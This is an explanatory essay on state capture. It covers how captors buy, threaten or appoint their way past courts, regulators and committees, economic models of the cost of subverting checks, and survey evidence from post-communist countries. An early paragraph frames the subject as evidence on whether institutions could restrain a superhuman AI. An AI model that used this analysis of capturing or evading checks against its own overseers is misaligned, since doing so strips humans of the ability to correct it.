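# State capture by oligarchs and private interests

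## What state capture is

State capture is the takeover of public institutions by the people, firms or groups that those institutions exist to constrain. The captor might pay legislators for a favourable law or install an ally at the head of the tax authority. The term came into use in the 1990s to describe the former Soviet bloc and its new oligarchs, very rich business owners who used their wealth to gain political power, and used that power to get richer. Scholars have since applied it to South Africa under Jacob Zuma, Hungary under Viktor Orbán, Sri Lanka under the Rajapaksa family and many other countries.

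Courts, regulators, prosecutors, legislatures, elections and a free press are checks on powerful agents because each can stop, expose or punish them. A check works only if the agent it constrains cannot take it over. A captured institution may keep the same offices and staff. A captured regulator, for example, still holds hearings and issues rulings, so outsiders may be slow to notice that the rulings now favor whoever captured it.

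Some people argue that institutions could restrain superhuman AI, meaning an AI system or group of systems more capable than any human organisation at most tasks that matter for gaining and keeping power. They point out that corporations and states can already do far more than any individual, yet laws, courts and elections keep most of them within bounds. Similar institutions could restrain AI only if the AI did not control them. In cases of state capture, people gained control of the institutions meant to restrain them, so these cases give some evidence of how much that takes and what has resisted it.

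### The original definition and its neighbours

*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) gave the definition of state capture that most later ones are based on. It examined countries leaving communism, where governments were writing the basic rules of a market economy almost from nothing and firms could pay to influence them. It defines state capture as firms shaping laws, decrees or regulations by making illicit private payments to public officials. For example, a trader would be capturing the state by paying members of parliament to write an export rule that only one company can satisfy.

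In administrative corruption, unlike state capture, someone pays officials to bend the application of existing rules. A familiar example is a driver who bribes a policeman to escape a traffic fine. A large firm that bribes a politician for an exemption from a regulation is doing the same thing, as Hellman and Kaufmann explained in *State Capture in Transition*, their 2018 submission to the South African judicial commission on capture. The distinction depends on whether the money goes into making a rule or getting round one, not on the size of the bribe or the rank of the official.

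In *State Capture Matters* (2024), Kaufmann recalls an encounter with administrative corruption in Kyiv, where he went soon after the Soviet collapse to open the World Bank's mission and needed an office. An official at the Ministry of Real Estate offered him premises and housing in exchange for tens of thousands of dollars, payable into a private account in Vienna, and had brought a lawyer and a document ready for signature. The official had more power in that meeting. Hellman and Kaufmann came to think that in much high-level corruption the private party has more power, and that the usual definition of corruption, the abuse of public office for private gain, misdirects attention to the official.

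In the 2000 paper, influence means the power to shape rules without private payments to officials. It comes from a firm's size, its ownership ties to the state or its long dealings with ministries. If a ministry routinely consults the director of a big state-owned steelworks before drafting rules about steel, the director has influence and need not bribe anyone. Hellman and colleagues found that large incumbents tended to inherit influence from the old system, while newer firms turned to capture to compete with them. Some of what the newer firms bought was basic protection, such as secure property rights, that the state should have provided to everyone.

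Regulatory capture is the oldest and narrowest of these ideas. It means control of a regulator by the industry it regulates. Its standard source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although the phrase never appears there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article. Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In one of his examples, railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks by 1930. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

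Stigler also explained why an industry would want rules rather than money. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, and the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, which the quotas let them avoid. In return for such favours, an industry gives a political party the votes and resources it needs. On this view, lecturing regulators is useless. Stigler wrote that to get a different commission, one must change its political support and reward the commissioners for something other than their services to the industry.

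The thesis is too sweeping, and a ProMarket reassessment fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The remark about rewards still holds despite this criticism, because it ties a check's independence to the concrete matter of who can help or harm the people who run it.

### How the concept widened

The 2000 definition has a business that does the capturing, an official with something to sell, and a payment between them. Many real cases lack one of the three. The anthropologist Janine Wedel described "institutional nomads" in 1990s Russia, who moved between public and private posts according to which gave better access or looser rules. It is hard to say whether such a person is the business or the official in the transaction. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, observes that in many recent cases political elites seem to drive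 the process more than business does. Hungary and Turkey are among the cases usually cited. These elites' motives differ somewhat from an oligarch's, because a leader who has stolen in office needs to stay in power to remain protected from prosecution.

*State Capture*, a 2025 paper by Saunders and Malone for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, defines captors as any individuals or groups with enough influence or control over state institutions to turn public power to their private advantage at the public's expense. Captors may be inside the state, outside it, or both, and they may be foreign. The paper's examples include family dynasties, religious groups, drug cartels and other governments. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis* limits captors to private actors but widens the means of capture to include control over resources and the threat of violence. It also covers how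 policy is implemented as well as how it is made.

Kaufmann argues that capture is often legal by design, because the captors helped write the laws that would otherwise forbid it. Rules on campaign finance and lobbying are the obvious places to look for this. *Varieties of state capture* (Ismail 2025) gives an example from South Korea, drawing on work by the political scientist Jong-sung You. The electronics group Samsung had repeatedly been accused of bribing prosecutors, judges and other officials. According to You, after anti-corruption reforms it shifted its effort to influencing the rules on corporate governance, tax and inheritance that determine whether the founding family keeps control. If that is right, bribery cases can fall while capture increases, and the number of convictions will be a misleading measure of capture.

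In the wide sense, state capture is control or strong influence over state institutions that makes them serve the captor's private interest at public expense. A powerful firm that paid no bribes may qualify under this definition, whereas the 2000 scheme classed such a firm as having only influence. The wide sense is better for studying checks, since a regulator that has stopped restraining a firm has failed whether or not anyone paid. Its drawback is that people will disagree about what counts as "at public expense", which is a judgement, whereas a payment is a fact one could in principle look up.

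### What captors go after

Dávid-Barrett divides the targets into the making of rules, their implementation, and the bodies that hold power to account.

Controlling how rules are made means controlling elections, the constitution, the legislature and, in some countries, the army and police. Orbán in Hungary and the Rajapaksas in Sri Lanka each returned from opposition with a majority large enough to amend the constitution, and each amended it immediately. The Sri Lankan government stripped the anti-corruption agency of its constitutional status and its power to open investigations, and abolished the commissions that oversaw procurement and the audit service.

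Implementation covers budgets, public contracts and jobs. Contracts are valuable because public procurement makes up on average about 30 per cent of public spending in the rich countries of the OECD. Jobs matter because a loyal appointee keeps making decisions useful to the patron without further payment. Some governments fill posts only in an "acting" capacity, so that the holder must keep proving loyalty to stay. Where patronage works well, appointees work out what the patron wants and do it without being told.

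The accountability bodies include courts, prosecutors, auditors, the press, civil society groups and universities. A captor can usually weaken them without closing them. Governments have cut auditors' budgets, withdrawn state advertising from critical newspapers and steered broadcasting licences to friends. In Hungary, new rules let politicians decide which judge would hear a case, so they could send sensitive cases to friendly courts. Appointing power, the authority to hire and dismiss the people who run the checks, is part of all these categories, and a captor who holds it can use it to influence a prosecutor, a regulator or the head of a state company.

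Dávid-Barrett presents these targets as options, and few captors pursue all of them, so capture comes in degrees. Saunders and Malone point out that a single institution may be captured "completely or in part", with only some of its people serving the captor. Whether a captor can be restrained depends more on the state of the checks as a whole. In partial capture, the captor controls some checks, but others can still stop or remove that captor. In wholesale capture, the captor controls so many that the rest can do neither. Results for Development, which presents Kaufmann's index of capture in 172 countries on its *State Capture Matters* page, argues for preventing a descent into "full capture" because it is much harder to reverse.

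Counting institutions does not locate the threshold between the two, as Sri Lanka shows. Local elections were due there in 2023, but the government refused to release the money for them. The Supreme Court issued interim orders so that the vote could go ahead, and parliament threatened an inquiry into the judges. The court later ruled that the failure to hold the elections had breached constitutional rights, and the president rejected the ruling. The court was therefore not captured, but its decisions had little effect at the time. The dispute ended when the presidency changed hands in the 2024 national election. In Myanmar, by contrast, the 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military and required the support of more than three-quarters of parliament for any amendment, which gave the army a veto over every lawful way of reducing its power.

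Ismail adds that in weak states, where rules exist mainly on paper, a captor can bypass the institutions and make private deals with whoever governs. Capture in the full sense therefore depends partly on institutions having worked well enough to be worth taking over.

### Hard examples

Suppose an industry association publishes its evidence, meets the minister on the record and gets the amendment it wanted. On the 2000 definition this is influence, since no official received a private payment. On the wide definition it is still ordinary politics unless something more happens. Dávid-Barrett defends lobbying because legislators cannot foresee every effect of a law and those affected can inform them. There is more reason for suspicion when lobbyists rely on money instead of evidence, or meet officials in secret. In a 2022 study that Saunders and Malone cite, the Australian Democracy Network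 describes state capture by the fossil fuel and arms industries through political money, lobbying and the exchange of staff with government. Those tactics would justify an investigation, but they do not show whether Australian institutions can still decide against the two industries on important matters, which is the test for capture.

It is harder to say whether a party that depends on one donor's money has been captured. The donation may be public and lawful, and Stigler would have regarded it as the normal price of policy. But a party that would collapse without its donor would find it hard to refuse a request. This dependence becomes capture only if someone uses it to obtain favours. For example, a 2011 inquiry in Quebec found that municipal governments were awarding contracts to construction companies that illegally financed political parties in return, and that the companies had colluded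 to raise the base price the public paid for the work.

A president who steers one contract to a friend is showing favouritism, which is administrative corruption if the friend pays for it. *State Capture and Inequality* (Dávid-Barrett, 2021) discusses a much larger case under the heading of capture. While prime minister of Malaysia, Najib Razak also chaired the state investment fund 1MDB, and used that position to embezzle money and direct funds to cronies. The term "capture" adds something to a charge of large-scale theft when the leader also acts against those who might investigate, for example by replacing a prosecutor or cutting the auditor's funding. The damage then extends to every later case that the prosecutor or auditor would have handled.

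The last example involves two states. A company with property abroad persuades its home government to act against the government of the country where it operates, as critics have long said of United Fruit and Guatemala. Saunders and Malone's definition allows for foreign captors, but the host state may not be captured, and may be under attack because it is resisting the company. If either state is captured, it is the home government, whose diplomats or soldiers are serving the company's financial interests. But if that government would have intervened anyway, for strategic or ideological reasons, the company has not captured it, even if the company welcomed the intervention.

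### Capture or ordinary politics?

Examples like these strengthen the objection that "state capture" has become a label for any influence the speaker dislikes. Ismail finds the term hard to distinguish from older ones such as clientelism, machine politics and crony capitalism. Scholars have applied it to countries as different as South Korea, which scored 81 out of 100 in the monitoring group Freedom House's 2024 ratings of political freedom, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which scored 18. Saunders and Malone concede that signs of capture can resemble hard partisan politics, sharp business practice or local customs of gift-giving. People accused of capture can also use the term against others. When journalists were accusing the Gupta family of capturing the South African state, the family's public relations firm, Bell Pottinger, ran a campaign claiming that white-owned monopolies had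 captured it.

The objection is a sound complaint about how the term is used, but it shows only that distinguishing capture from politics takes evidence. Dávid-Barrett borrows a standard that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss devised for regulatory capture. It requires showing that the supposed captor intended to divert the institution and acted on that intention, identifying the mechanism, and showing that the mechanism produced the outcome. Carpenter and Moss were objecting to a habit, which they trace to Stigler, of identifying who gained from a policy and inferring that they arranged it.

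Stigler compared truck weight limits across the American states in 1932–33 and found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways carried freight over longer distances (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. The railway result is consistent with railways lobbying to protect their short-haul trade, but it might also reflect thinly settled states with long distances and their own need for heavy trucks. The regression included no data on lobbying, payments or the drafting of bills.

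Useful evidence of state capture would include a ledger of payments, a statute in the beneficiary's own wording, an appointment that skipped the usual procedure, or the dismissal of an official who had just refused a request. It also helps to know whether the institution would have behaved the same way had the suspected captor done nothing, and whether it has recently decided anything important against them. Requiring this kind of evidence will miss some real capture, particularly where appointees guess their patron's wishes and there is no instruction to find. That seems acceptable, because under a lower standard anyone who lost an argument over policy could claim that the winners had captured the state.

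A case that qualifies as state capture raises four questions: which checks did the captor take, by what means, which checks held, and what ended the capture? The means may be bribery, threats, appointments or delay, and they matter because a court protected against one may be vulnerable to another. A check that held, such as a newspaper that stayed independent, is informative mainly if the captor tried to take it. Ismail finds that economic crisis can drive a captured leader from office, but the conditions that allowed the capture usually remain. In Dávid-Barrett's account of Russia, the oligarchs captured privatisation, and then President Vladimir Putin used the powers of the state to decide which of them would go on profiting.

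## Models of when a check can be bought

The cost of subversion is the money a captor must spend, or the risk it must take, to make a check fail through bribery, threats, appointments or delay. Economists have built simple models to work out when that cost is high enough to protect a court, an inspector or a committee. The models leave out a great deal, but each gives a condition to look for in real cases. Some of the results are surprising. In one model, buying a committee of five costs much less than buying a single official.

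### Fines and the cost of subversion

Between 1887 and 1917, the United States moved much of its control of business from the courts to new regulatory agencies. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) proposed that this happened because large companies had learned to defeat the courts.

In their model, a firm can pay for a precaution, such as safety equipment, or skip it and risk a fine. It can escape the fine by making trouble for the judge, for instance by attacking the judge's character, funding political opponents or dragging out the case. The judge benefits from enforcing the law, perhaps through career credit or a clear conscience, but gives way once the trouble outweighs the benefit. The cost of subversion is what the firm must spend to cause that much trouble, and the firm subverts the court when the fine is larger than this cost.

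Suppose a firm gains 50 by breaking a rule, has a one-half chance of being caught, and can subvert the court for 80. If caught, it will pay a fine below 80 but subvert the court to avoid a larger one. Getting caught therefore costs it at most 80, so the expected cost of breaking the rule is at most 40. Since that is less than the gain of 50, the firm will break the rule however large the fine is.

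Now suppose that subverting the court costs 120. A fine of 110 has an expected cost of 55, which exceeds the gain of 50, and paying it costs less than subverting the court, so the firm complies. Raising the fine to 1,000 would add almost no deterrence, because the firm would spend 120 to avoid it. Deterrence requires the cost of subversion to exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. With a probability of one half, that threshold is 100 for a gain of 50 and 1,000 for a gain of 500.

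The threshold rises with the gain, and the gain rises with the size of the firm, but Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the cost of intimidating a judge does not. A large but incomplete survey of American industry in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20 million. A railway might easily afford to subvert a court that small firms could not. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2002) went on to model how the wealthy subvert courts more generally.

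Regulators have an advantage in this model because they can induce firms to take precautions with smaller fines. Say a precaution costs 50 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If a court fines the firm after every accident, the precaution reduces the risk of a fine by only five percentage points, so the fine must exceed 1,000 to make the precaution worth buying. If the court fines only careless firms, the fine must exceed 500. If an inspector has an even chance of noticing that the precaution is missing, the fine need only exceed 100. When subversion costs 300, only the inspector's fine will work, because a firm would find it cheaper to subvert the court than to pay either of the court's fines.

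This reasoning counts against the economist Gary Becker's proposal to save on enforcement by catching few offenders and punishing them very severely. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that severe penalties give offenders a reason to spend heavily on subversion. Where subversion is so cheap that even small fines fail, they think a government does best to leave the harm alone. In 1992 Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission that could not stand up to large enterprises. It drew up lists of potential monopolists among small firms such as bakeries, whose owners often paid bribes to get off the lists.

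Glaeser and Shleifer compare two securities markets of the 1990s to illustrate the middle range, where their model predicts that regulation works better than litigation. Poland created an independent commission with strict rules, and its stock market grew quickly. The Czech Republic relied largely on its courts, and its market collapsed amid fraud. The contrast fits the model, but two countries that differ in many other ways cannot prove it. A later reply, *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, objects that private parties can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in every case. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that regulators can be captured. They argue for regulation because its fines are smaller and, in a related paper, because regulators have stronger incentives to find violations.

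The timing of the spending affects whether a fine deters the firm. Glaeser and Shleifer describe the firm as investing in its means of intimidation before any accident, but their thresholds fit a firm that spends the money only after detection. If the firm in the first example had to spend its 80 in advance, whether or not anyone caught it, subversion would cost more than the 50 it stood to gain, and a fine above 100 would deter it. But a firm can reuse its means of intimidation, and an outlay of 80 spread over ten violations comes to only 8 for each.

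The model also takes the cost of subversion as given, with no bargaining between the firm and the judge over a bribe. Bargaining matters when two rich parties want opposite rulings, because the judge can then auction the decision. Such competition raises the bribe needed to buy a judge or legislator but does not make either more honest. In the fight between Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould for control of the Erie railroad, Gould won in the New York legislature by paying larger bribes to more of its members.

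### The price of an honest report

In most governments the official who sees a violation is not the one who punishes it, so a captor can also influence what the first official tells the second. The standard treatment is *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper by the French economist Jean Tirole, who published it in a journal in 1986. It sets out a hierarchy of three levels: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who can obtain it, and an agent whom the supervisor watches. The principal might be a ministry, the supervisor an inspector and the agent a factory.

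If the ministry can see every payment between the inspector and the factory, it can get honest reports by paying the inspector a flat wage. The wage does not depend on the report, so the inspector gains nothing by lying. If payments are hidden, the inspector and the factory can agree on whatever report is best for the two of them and split the proceeds. In Tirole's starkest example, the ministry has no other evidence about quality, so it can get no information however much it pays and may as well not employ an inspector.

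Later models in this line are used to find a contract that leaves the inspector with nothing to gain from silence. The usual solution is to reward the inspector for reporting defects. Suppose an inspector finds a defect that would cost the factory 100 if exposed. The factory will pay up to 100 to keep it quiet, so the ministry must offer more than 100 for the report. If exposure would cost the factory 10,000, the reward must exceed 10,000, even though the inspector's work is the same. A higher salary helps only if taking the bribe puts it at risk, since otherwise the inspector keeps it either way.

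In practice the reward can be smaller, because a hidden favour usually costs the giver more than it is worth to the recipient. If every 100 the factory spends is worth only 60 to the inspector, the ministry can outbid the factory with just over 60, or just over 6,000 in the larger case. The reward must still rise in proportion to the stakes, but the ministry can reduce it by making favours harder to deliver.

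Banning cash bribes makes collusion somewhat harder, though Tirole expects most favours to take other forms. Defence contractors, for example, hire civil servants they have dealt with. According to the sociologist Michel Crozier, foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly protected their workers from higher management in return for a quieter workshop. Such exchanges depend on trust, which grows when the same people deal with each other for years. Tirole therefore favours rotating supervisors and using outside auditors, even though outsiders see less of what goes on. He also thinks the problem explains some of the rigidity of bureaucracies, since officials with no discretion have few favours to sell.

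Preventing favours can have drawbacks. Regulators may accept a lower salary because they expect a well-paid job in the industry later, and the prospect attracts skilled people. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) found that, unlike a complete ban, a conditional restriction on such jobs could keep much of this benefit while still deterring capture.

The ministry could also tie the inspector's pay to something it can observe, such as the number of accidents. This works well if the inspector does not mind risk, but accidents happen even in well-run factories, and most people would want extra pay if their income depended on them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, found that the cost of preventing collusion rises steadily with the supervisor's dislike of risk.

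Rewards for bad news give inspectors a reason to invent it, or to demand money for not inventing it. Tirole's examples concern supervisors who hide faults, and he mentions blackmail only in passing. He also assumes that the principal wants the truth, which is a more serious limitation for state capture. If the minister is a friend of the factory's owner, no contract for the inspector will help, because the minister would have to offer the reward and would rather the inspector kept quiet. Tirole does point out that the top two levels can collude against the bottom one, as police and courts might against a defendant, and that a special police force to check the police raises the question of who checks that force.

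### Buying a committee

*Bribing Voters* (Ernesto Dal Bó, 2004) showed that having several people vote on a decision can make it easier to buy, although a captor would presumably have to bribe more of them. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and each member loses 100 if a certain measure passes. Without bribes, they would reject it. A captor then offers each member 101 for a yes vote that is decisive, meaning that changing it would change the result, and 1 for a yes vote that is not.

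Each member can work out what to do without knowing how the others will vote:

| Other members voting yes | Outcome for a member who votes no | Outcome for a member who votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Measure fails: 0 | Measure fails, bribe of 1: +1 |
| Exactly two | Measure fails: 0 | Measure passes, bribe of 101: +1 |
| Three or four | Measure passes: −100 | Measure passes, bribe of 1: −99 |

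In every row, a member does better by 1 by voting yes, so all five vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the captor pays each member 1, or 5 in total. The members lose 100 each, or 500 in total. A single official facing the same loss of 100 would have charged the captor 101.

The trick works because each member usually cannot prevent the loss the measure imposes on them. A member who expects the others to give in will suffer the loss anyway and may as well take the 1. Talking beforehand does not help, because even if all five promise to vote no, each can still gain 1 by breaking the promise. They would need an agreement with penalties for breaking it, which Dal Bó suggests is one thing a disciplined political party provides.

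The captor must convince the members that it would pay. If exactly three of them voted yes, each vote would be decisive and the captor would owe 303, which it expects never to pay. The captor must also be able to tell which votes were decisive. In the version published in 2007, Dal Bó calls the ability to reward decisive votes differently a key condition of the result.

Under a secret ballot, the captor cannot see who voted yes, so it can only promise money if the measure passes. To make a majority want the measure to pass, it has to compensate three members in full, at a cost of about 300. For a committee with an odd number of members N, the cost is (N+1)/2 times each member's loss. With 101 members who each stand to lose 100, the captor would pay about 5,100 under a secret ballot, compared with 101 if it could see and reward decisive votes. The protection disappears if an insider leaks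 the ballots.

The price also rises if voting yes harms a member personally, such as through a bad conscience or the anger of constituents, whether or not the vote is decisive. If this harm is equivalent to 20, the captor must offer 121 for a decisive yes and 21 for any other, so five votes cost 105. Four votes, at 84, would be enough, because the measure would still pass if one of those members switched. The captor now compensates members for the personal harm but still pays nothing for the 100 that each of them loses from the measure itself.

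These two protections partly conflict, because constituents can punish a member only if they can see the vote. If secrecy removed a penalty of 20, it would still be better than open voting, because it would raise the captor's cost from 84 to about 300. With a penalty of 100, open voting would be better, because four votes would cost 404. In Dal Bó's own, slightly different analysis, constituents who cannot see individual votes can still punish the whole committee for a bad result. He concludes that ballots should be secret in general elections, where voters answer to nobody, but that legislators should vote openly if their constituents are well informed and willing to remove them.

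Requiring unanimity makes every vote decisive, so the captor has to compensate all five members in full. However, a captor who wants to block a measure then needs only one of them, so a rule that protects a committee against approving bad measures may leave it unable to act against the captor. Criminal juries are an example. Glaeser and Shleifer quote the journalist Lincoln Steffens on the trial of the corrupt mayor of Minneapolis, where someone offered the jury foreman $28,000 to quit and hired a thug from Chicago to kill him.

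Dal Bó's work on committees is theoretical, and an offer as intricate as his would be hard to make discreetly. But simpler offers can exploit the same weakness. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) found that the cheapest way to guarantee a measure passes is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because the measure seems certain to pass anyway. In their model, larger committees and open voting make capture cheaper, while a high voting threshold combined with members who want different things makes it more expensive.

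Some indirect evidence suggests that favours are cheap. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics. His model would explain a ratio that large, but so might other things, including threats, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. He also assumes that only one outsider is making offers. A rival who wanted the measure defeated could drive up the price if they knew about the offers and could afford to compete.

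### Threats in place of payment

A captor who can hurt an official can get a favour for a smaller bribe. *Plata o Plomo?* (2006), by Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, models a captor who can combine bribes with threats. Its title, "silver or lead", is the offer made by Colombian drug cartels. Suppose that, without a threat, an official would require a bribe of 100 to make up for the guilt and the risk of prosecution. If the captor threatens a punishment that the official would pay 60 to avoid, a bribe of 40 is enough. If the official would pay 100 to avoid the punishment, no bribe is needed.

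Threats are also cheap because the captor pays to carry them out only when an official refuses. If punishing an official costs the captor 200 and one official in twenty refuses, the expected cost is 10 per official threatened. That cost falls as more officials give in. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, launched a campaign demanding that 463 of the 1,098 mayors in part of the country resign. Two months later, 222 mayors had resigned and two were dead.

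Most threats are less violent. The captor might start a long lawsuit or run a smear campaign, and Dal Bó and colleagues treat these as the same kind of punishment as violence. Glaeser and Shleifer say their model fits intimidation and legal tactics better than bribery, because the firm in it also makes trouble for the judge.

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella 2003) is an earlier model of threats alone, in which all politicians are honest. The wish for re-election is enough to make them choose good policies unless a pressure group can threaten them. They then choose good policies only in some circumstances, and an honest and able leader may adopt a bad policy or put off a reform. Rafael Di Tella told ProMarket that he had known several people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation, because they had to think about the consequences for themselves and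 their families. If he is right, replacing every dishonest regulator could leave an industry's influence much as it was.

Threats also affect who takes the job. In the 2006 model, an official who is threatened and takes the bribe is still worse off than one whom nobody approaches, because under threat he will accept a bribe smaller than what he loses by complying. Able people who can earn well elsewhere therefore stay out of public office. When Mario Blejer ran Argentina's central bank in 2002, banks could easily start legal action against their regulators. He asked for legal immunity for the central bank's directors, partly because he was having trouble recruiting good ones, and resigned after Congress refused.

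Immunity protects officials from malicious lawsuits, but it protects the corrupt as well as the honest. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces corruption where the judiciary is weak, since weak courts are easier to turn against honest officials. *Capture by Threat* adds that the public may benefit from rewarding those in power generously, ignoring negative stories about their private lives and electing "strong" leaders who can withstand pressure. This advice suits a country where the threats come from outside the government, but if the leader is the captor, it would shield the person most in need of checks.

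Both models assume that the captor will carry out the threat. This is a strong assumption, because punishing an official who has already refused costs money and does not secure the favour. A captor who deals with many officials still has a reason to do it, to frighten the next one. The models also assume that the official faces the captor alone. A judge with bodyguards, or one whose colleagues would publicise the threat, is harder to intimidate.

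### Why independence matters more than number

Anyone trying to capture a state usually faces several checks, any one of which might stop the attempt. Whether that makes capture unlikely depends on what the checks have in common. The following figures are illustrative and do not estimate the risk in any country.

Suppose the captor has a 0.3 chance of subverting each of four checks, say a court, a prosecutor, an auditor and a broadcaster. If the attempts are independent, so that success against one check doesn't make success against another more likely, the chance of subverting all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. Now suppose that a single appointing power can replace the head of any of the four, and that the captor has a 0.3 chance of gaining control of it. The chance of subverting all four is then 0.3.

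Adding checks helps only if they are independent. Ten independent checks would all fail about six times in a million, while ten under the same appointing power would all fail with probability 0.3. Even two independent checks, which would both fail with probability 0.09, are safer than any number that share one appointing power.

Even a small common weakness can account for most of the risk. If the four checks are independent except for a 0.05 chance that the captor gains the appointing power and takes them all at once, the chance that all four fall is about 0.058, seven times the figure for full independence. Adding more checks cannot bring it below 0.05.

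The same point holds for costs. In the first model, deterring a captor that stood to gain 500 and had an even chance of being detected required a cost of subversion above 1,000. Four independent checks that cost 300 each to subvert would be enough, since subverting them all would cost 1,200. But if the captor could take the appointing power for 300, it would get all four checks for that price, and the expected cost of 150 would not deter it. The captor could also use the appointments again for later violations, as with the firm that bought its means of intimidation in advance.

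These models assume that one working check is enough to stop the captor. Often several institutions must act in turn: the police investigate, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts and a prison holds the offender. The captor then needs only one to fail. With four independent stages and a 0.3 chance of subverting each, the chance that at least one fails is 0.76. More stages make the captor safer, so a long list of anti-corruption bodies may be a bad sign if each must wait for the one before it. Checks add protection when they can act separately, as when a newspaper can publish what a prosecutor has declined to pursue.

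Appointment is one of several ways that checks come to depend on each other. One ministry may control their budgets, or their staff may all fear the same armed group. Expectations can also link them. In Dal Bó's committee, each member gives in because resistance looks useless if the others give in, and a judge who expects the prosecutor to drop the case may give in for the same reason. Dependence can occasionally help the checks, because an attack on one may alert the others. Formal independence in a constitution is therefore weak evidence that checks are independent in practice. It is more useful to ask who could dismiss the head of each institution, and whether the same person could dismiss them all.

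In Glaeser and Shleifer's history, industrialists in the late nineteenth century influenced the party machines that chose many American judges. Woodrow Wilson, then campaigning for reform, argued that "selection is of more radical consequence than election." Reformers made the seemingly contradictory demands that voters be able to recall judges and that judges and civil servants have more secure jobs. Glaeser and Shleifer read both as ways of making subversion harder, since recall punishes a judge who gives in and job security weakens the machine's hold on judges and civil servants.

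According to Steffens, the Democratic machine in St. Louis put a young lawyer named Folk on its ticket by mistake. He was elected circuit attorney and began sending corrupt officials of both parties to jail. The people he was pursuing met and planned to offer him a political future or threaten him, have detectives search his past, and pay witnesses to stay out of town until the grand jury adjourned. They would have needed none of this with a prosecutor of their own choosing.

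## Surveys of firms and counts of favourable laws

The models of bribes and threats show when capturing the state would be profitable, but not how often firms do it or how much it harms everyone else. Captors seldom disclose their dealings, so researchers have relied on indirect evidence. Some asked managers what they had seen and paid. Others counted favours in published laws, searched procurement notices, or matched a ruling family's companies to tax records. The two best-known studies both find that capture hurts firms without connections, but they reach different conclusions about whether it slows the economy as a whole.

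### Asking managers

In the summer of 1999, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed firms in 22 post-communist countries. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, give the total as nearly 4,000 firms, though the table of country samples adds up to 3,626. Interviewers spoke to owners or senior managers in person, usually at 125 to 150 firms per country and at 552 in Russia. They chose firms at random, within quotas for size and ownership. The fullest results are in Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's study, which supplied the original definition of capture and also appeared in Spanish as *Capture al Estado, capture al día* (2001).

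Managers rated how much six practices had affected their own business: the sale of parliamentary votes, the sale of presidential decrees, the misuse of central bank funds, the sale of rulings in criminal cases, the sale of rulings in commercial cases, and illicit payments to political parties. For each practice, the researchers took the share of firms reporting a significant or very significant effect. A country's capture index is the average of the six shares. In Russia the shares were 35, 32, 47, 24, 27 and 24 per cent, in the order above, which gives an index of 32. Hungary's index was 7.

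The survey also identified captor firms, whose managers reported private payments to officials to influence the content of laws, decrees or regulations. They made up 9 per cent of firms in the average country, ranging from 2 per cent in Belarus and Uzbekistan to 24 per cent in Azerbaijan. A country with more captor firms could have a lower index. Lithuania had 14 per cent and an index of 11, while Russia had 9 per cent and an index of 32. Hellman and colleagues had expected some divergence, because one powerful monopoly can influence a country's laws more than many smaller firms bidding against each other.

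They classed eleven countries as high-capture, with indices from 21 in Romania to 41 in Azerbaijan, and eleven as low-capture, from 6 in Uzbekistan to 16 in Albania. The groups average about 30 and 10. But in a sample of 125 firms, a share near 20 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so Albania and Romania might not belong in different groups.

### What buying a law was worth

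Captor firms did very well in high-capture countries and rather badly elsewhere. The table gives average real sales growth over the previous three years, in per cent.

| Firms | High-capture countries | Low-capture countries |
|---|---|---|
| Captor firms | 31.1 | 13.0 |
| Other firms | 8.3 | 20.9 |
| All firms | 11.1 | 21.4 |

The last figure in the table is odd, since an average for all firms cannot exceed the averages of both groups that make it up. Some managers probably gave their sales but would not answer the question about payments, so their firms appear only in the total. Missing answers were common. The main analysis of sales growth used 1,617 firms, fewer than half of those interviewed.

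On these figures, captor firms in high-capture countries grew nearly four times as fast as other firms. Hellman and Kaufmann told the South African commission only that they grew "more than twice as fast". The lower multiple is closer to what remains after adjusting for size, ownership, innovation and country. In the adjusted analysis, the growth advantage of a captor firm, in percentage points, is

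−23.2 + 119.9 × (capture index, written as a fraction).

At Russia's index of 0.32, a captor firm would grow about 15 points more than a similar firm that paid nothing, and at Hungary's 0.07 about 15 points less. The two firms would grow equally at an index of 0.19, which is between Albania's and Romania's. In the average high-capture country, the captor firm's advantage is about 12 points, roughly half the raw difference in the table. These estimates are imprecise, and the penalty in low-capture countries is only marginally significant, so it is safer to conclude that captor firms gained no advantage there than that capture harmed them.

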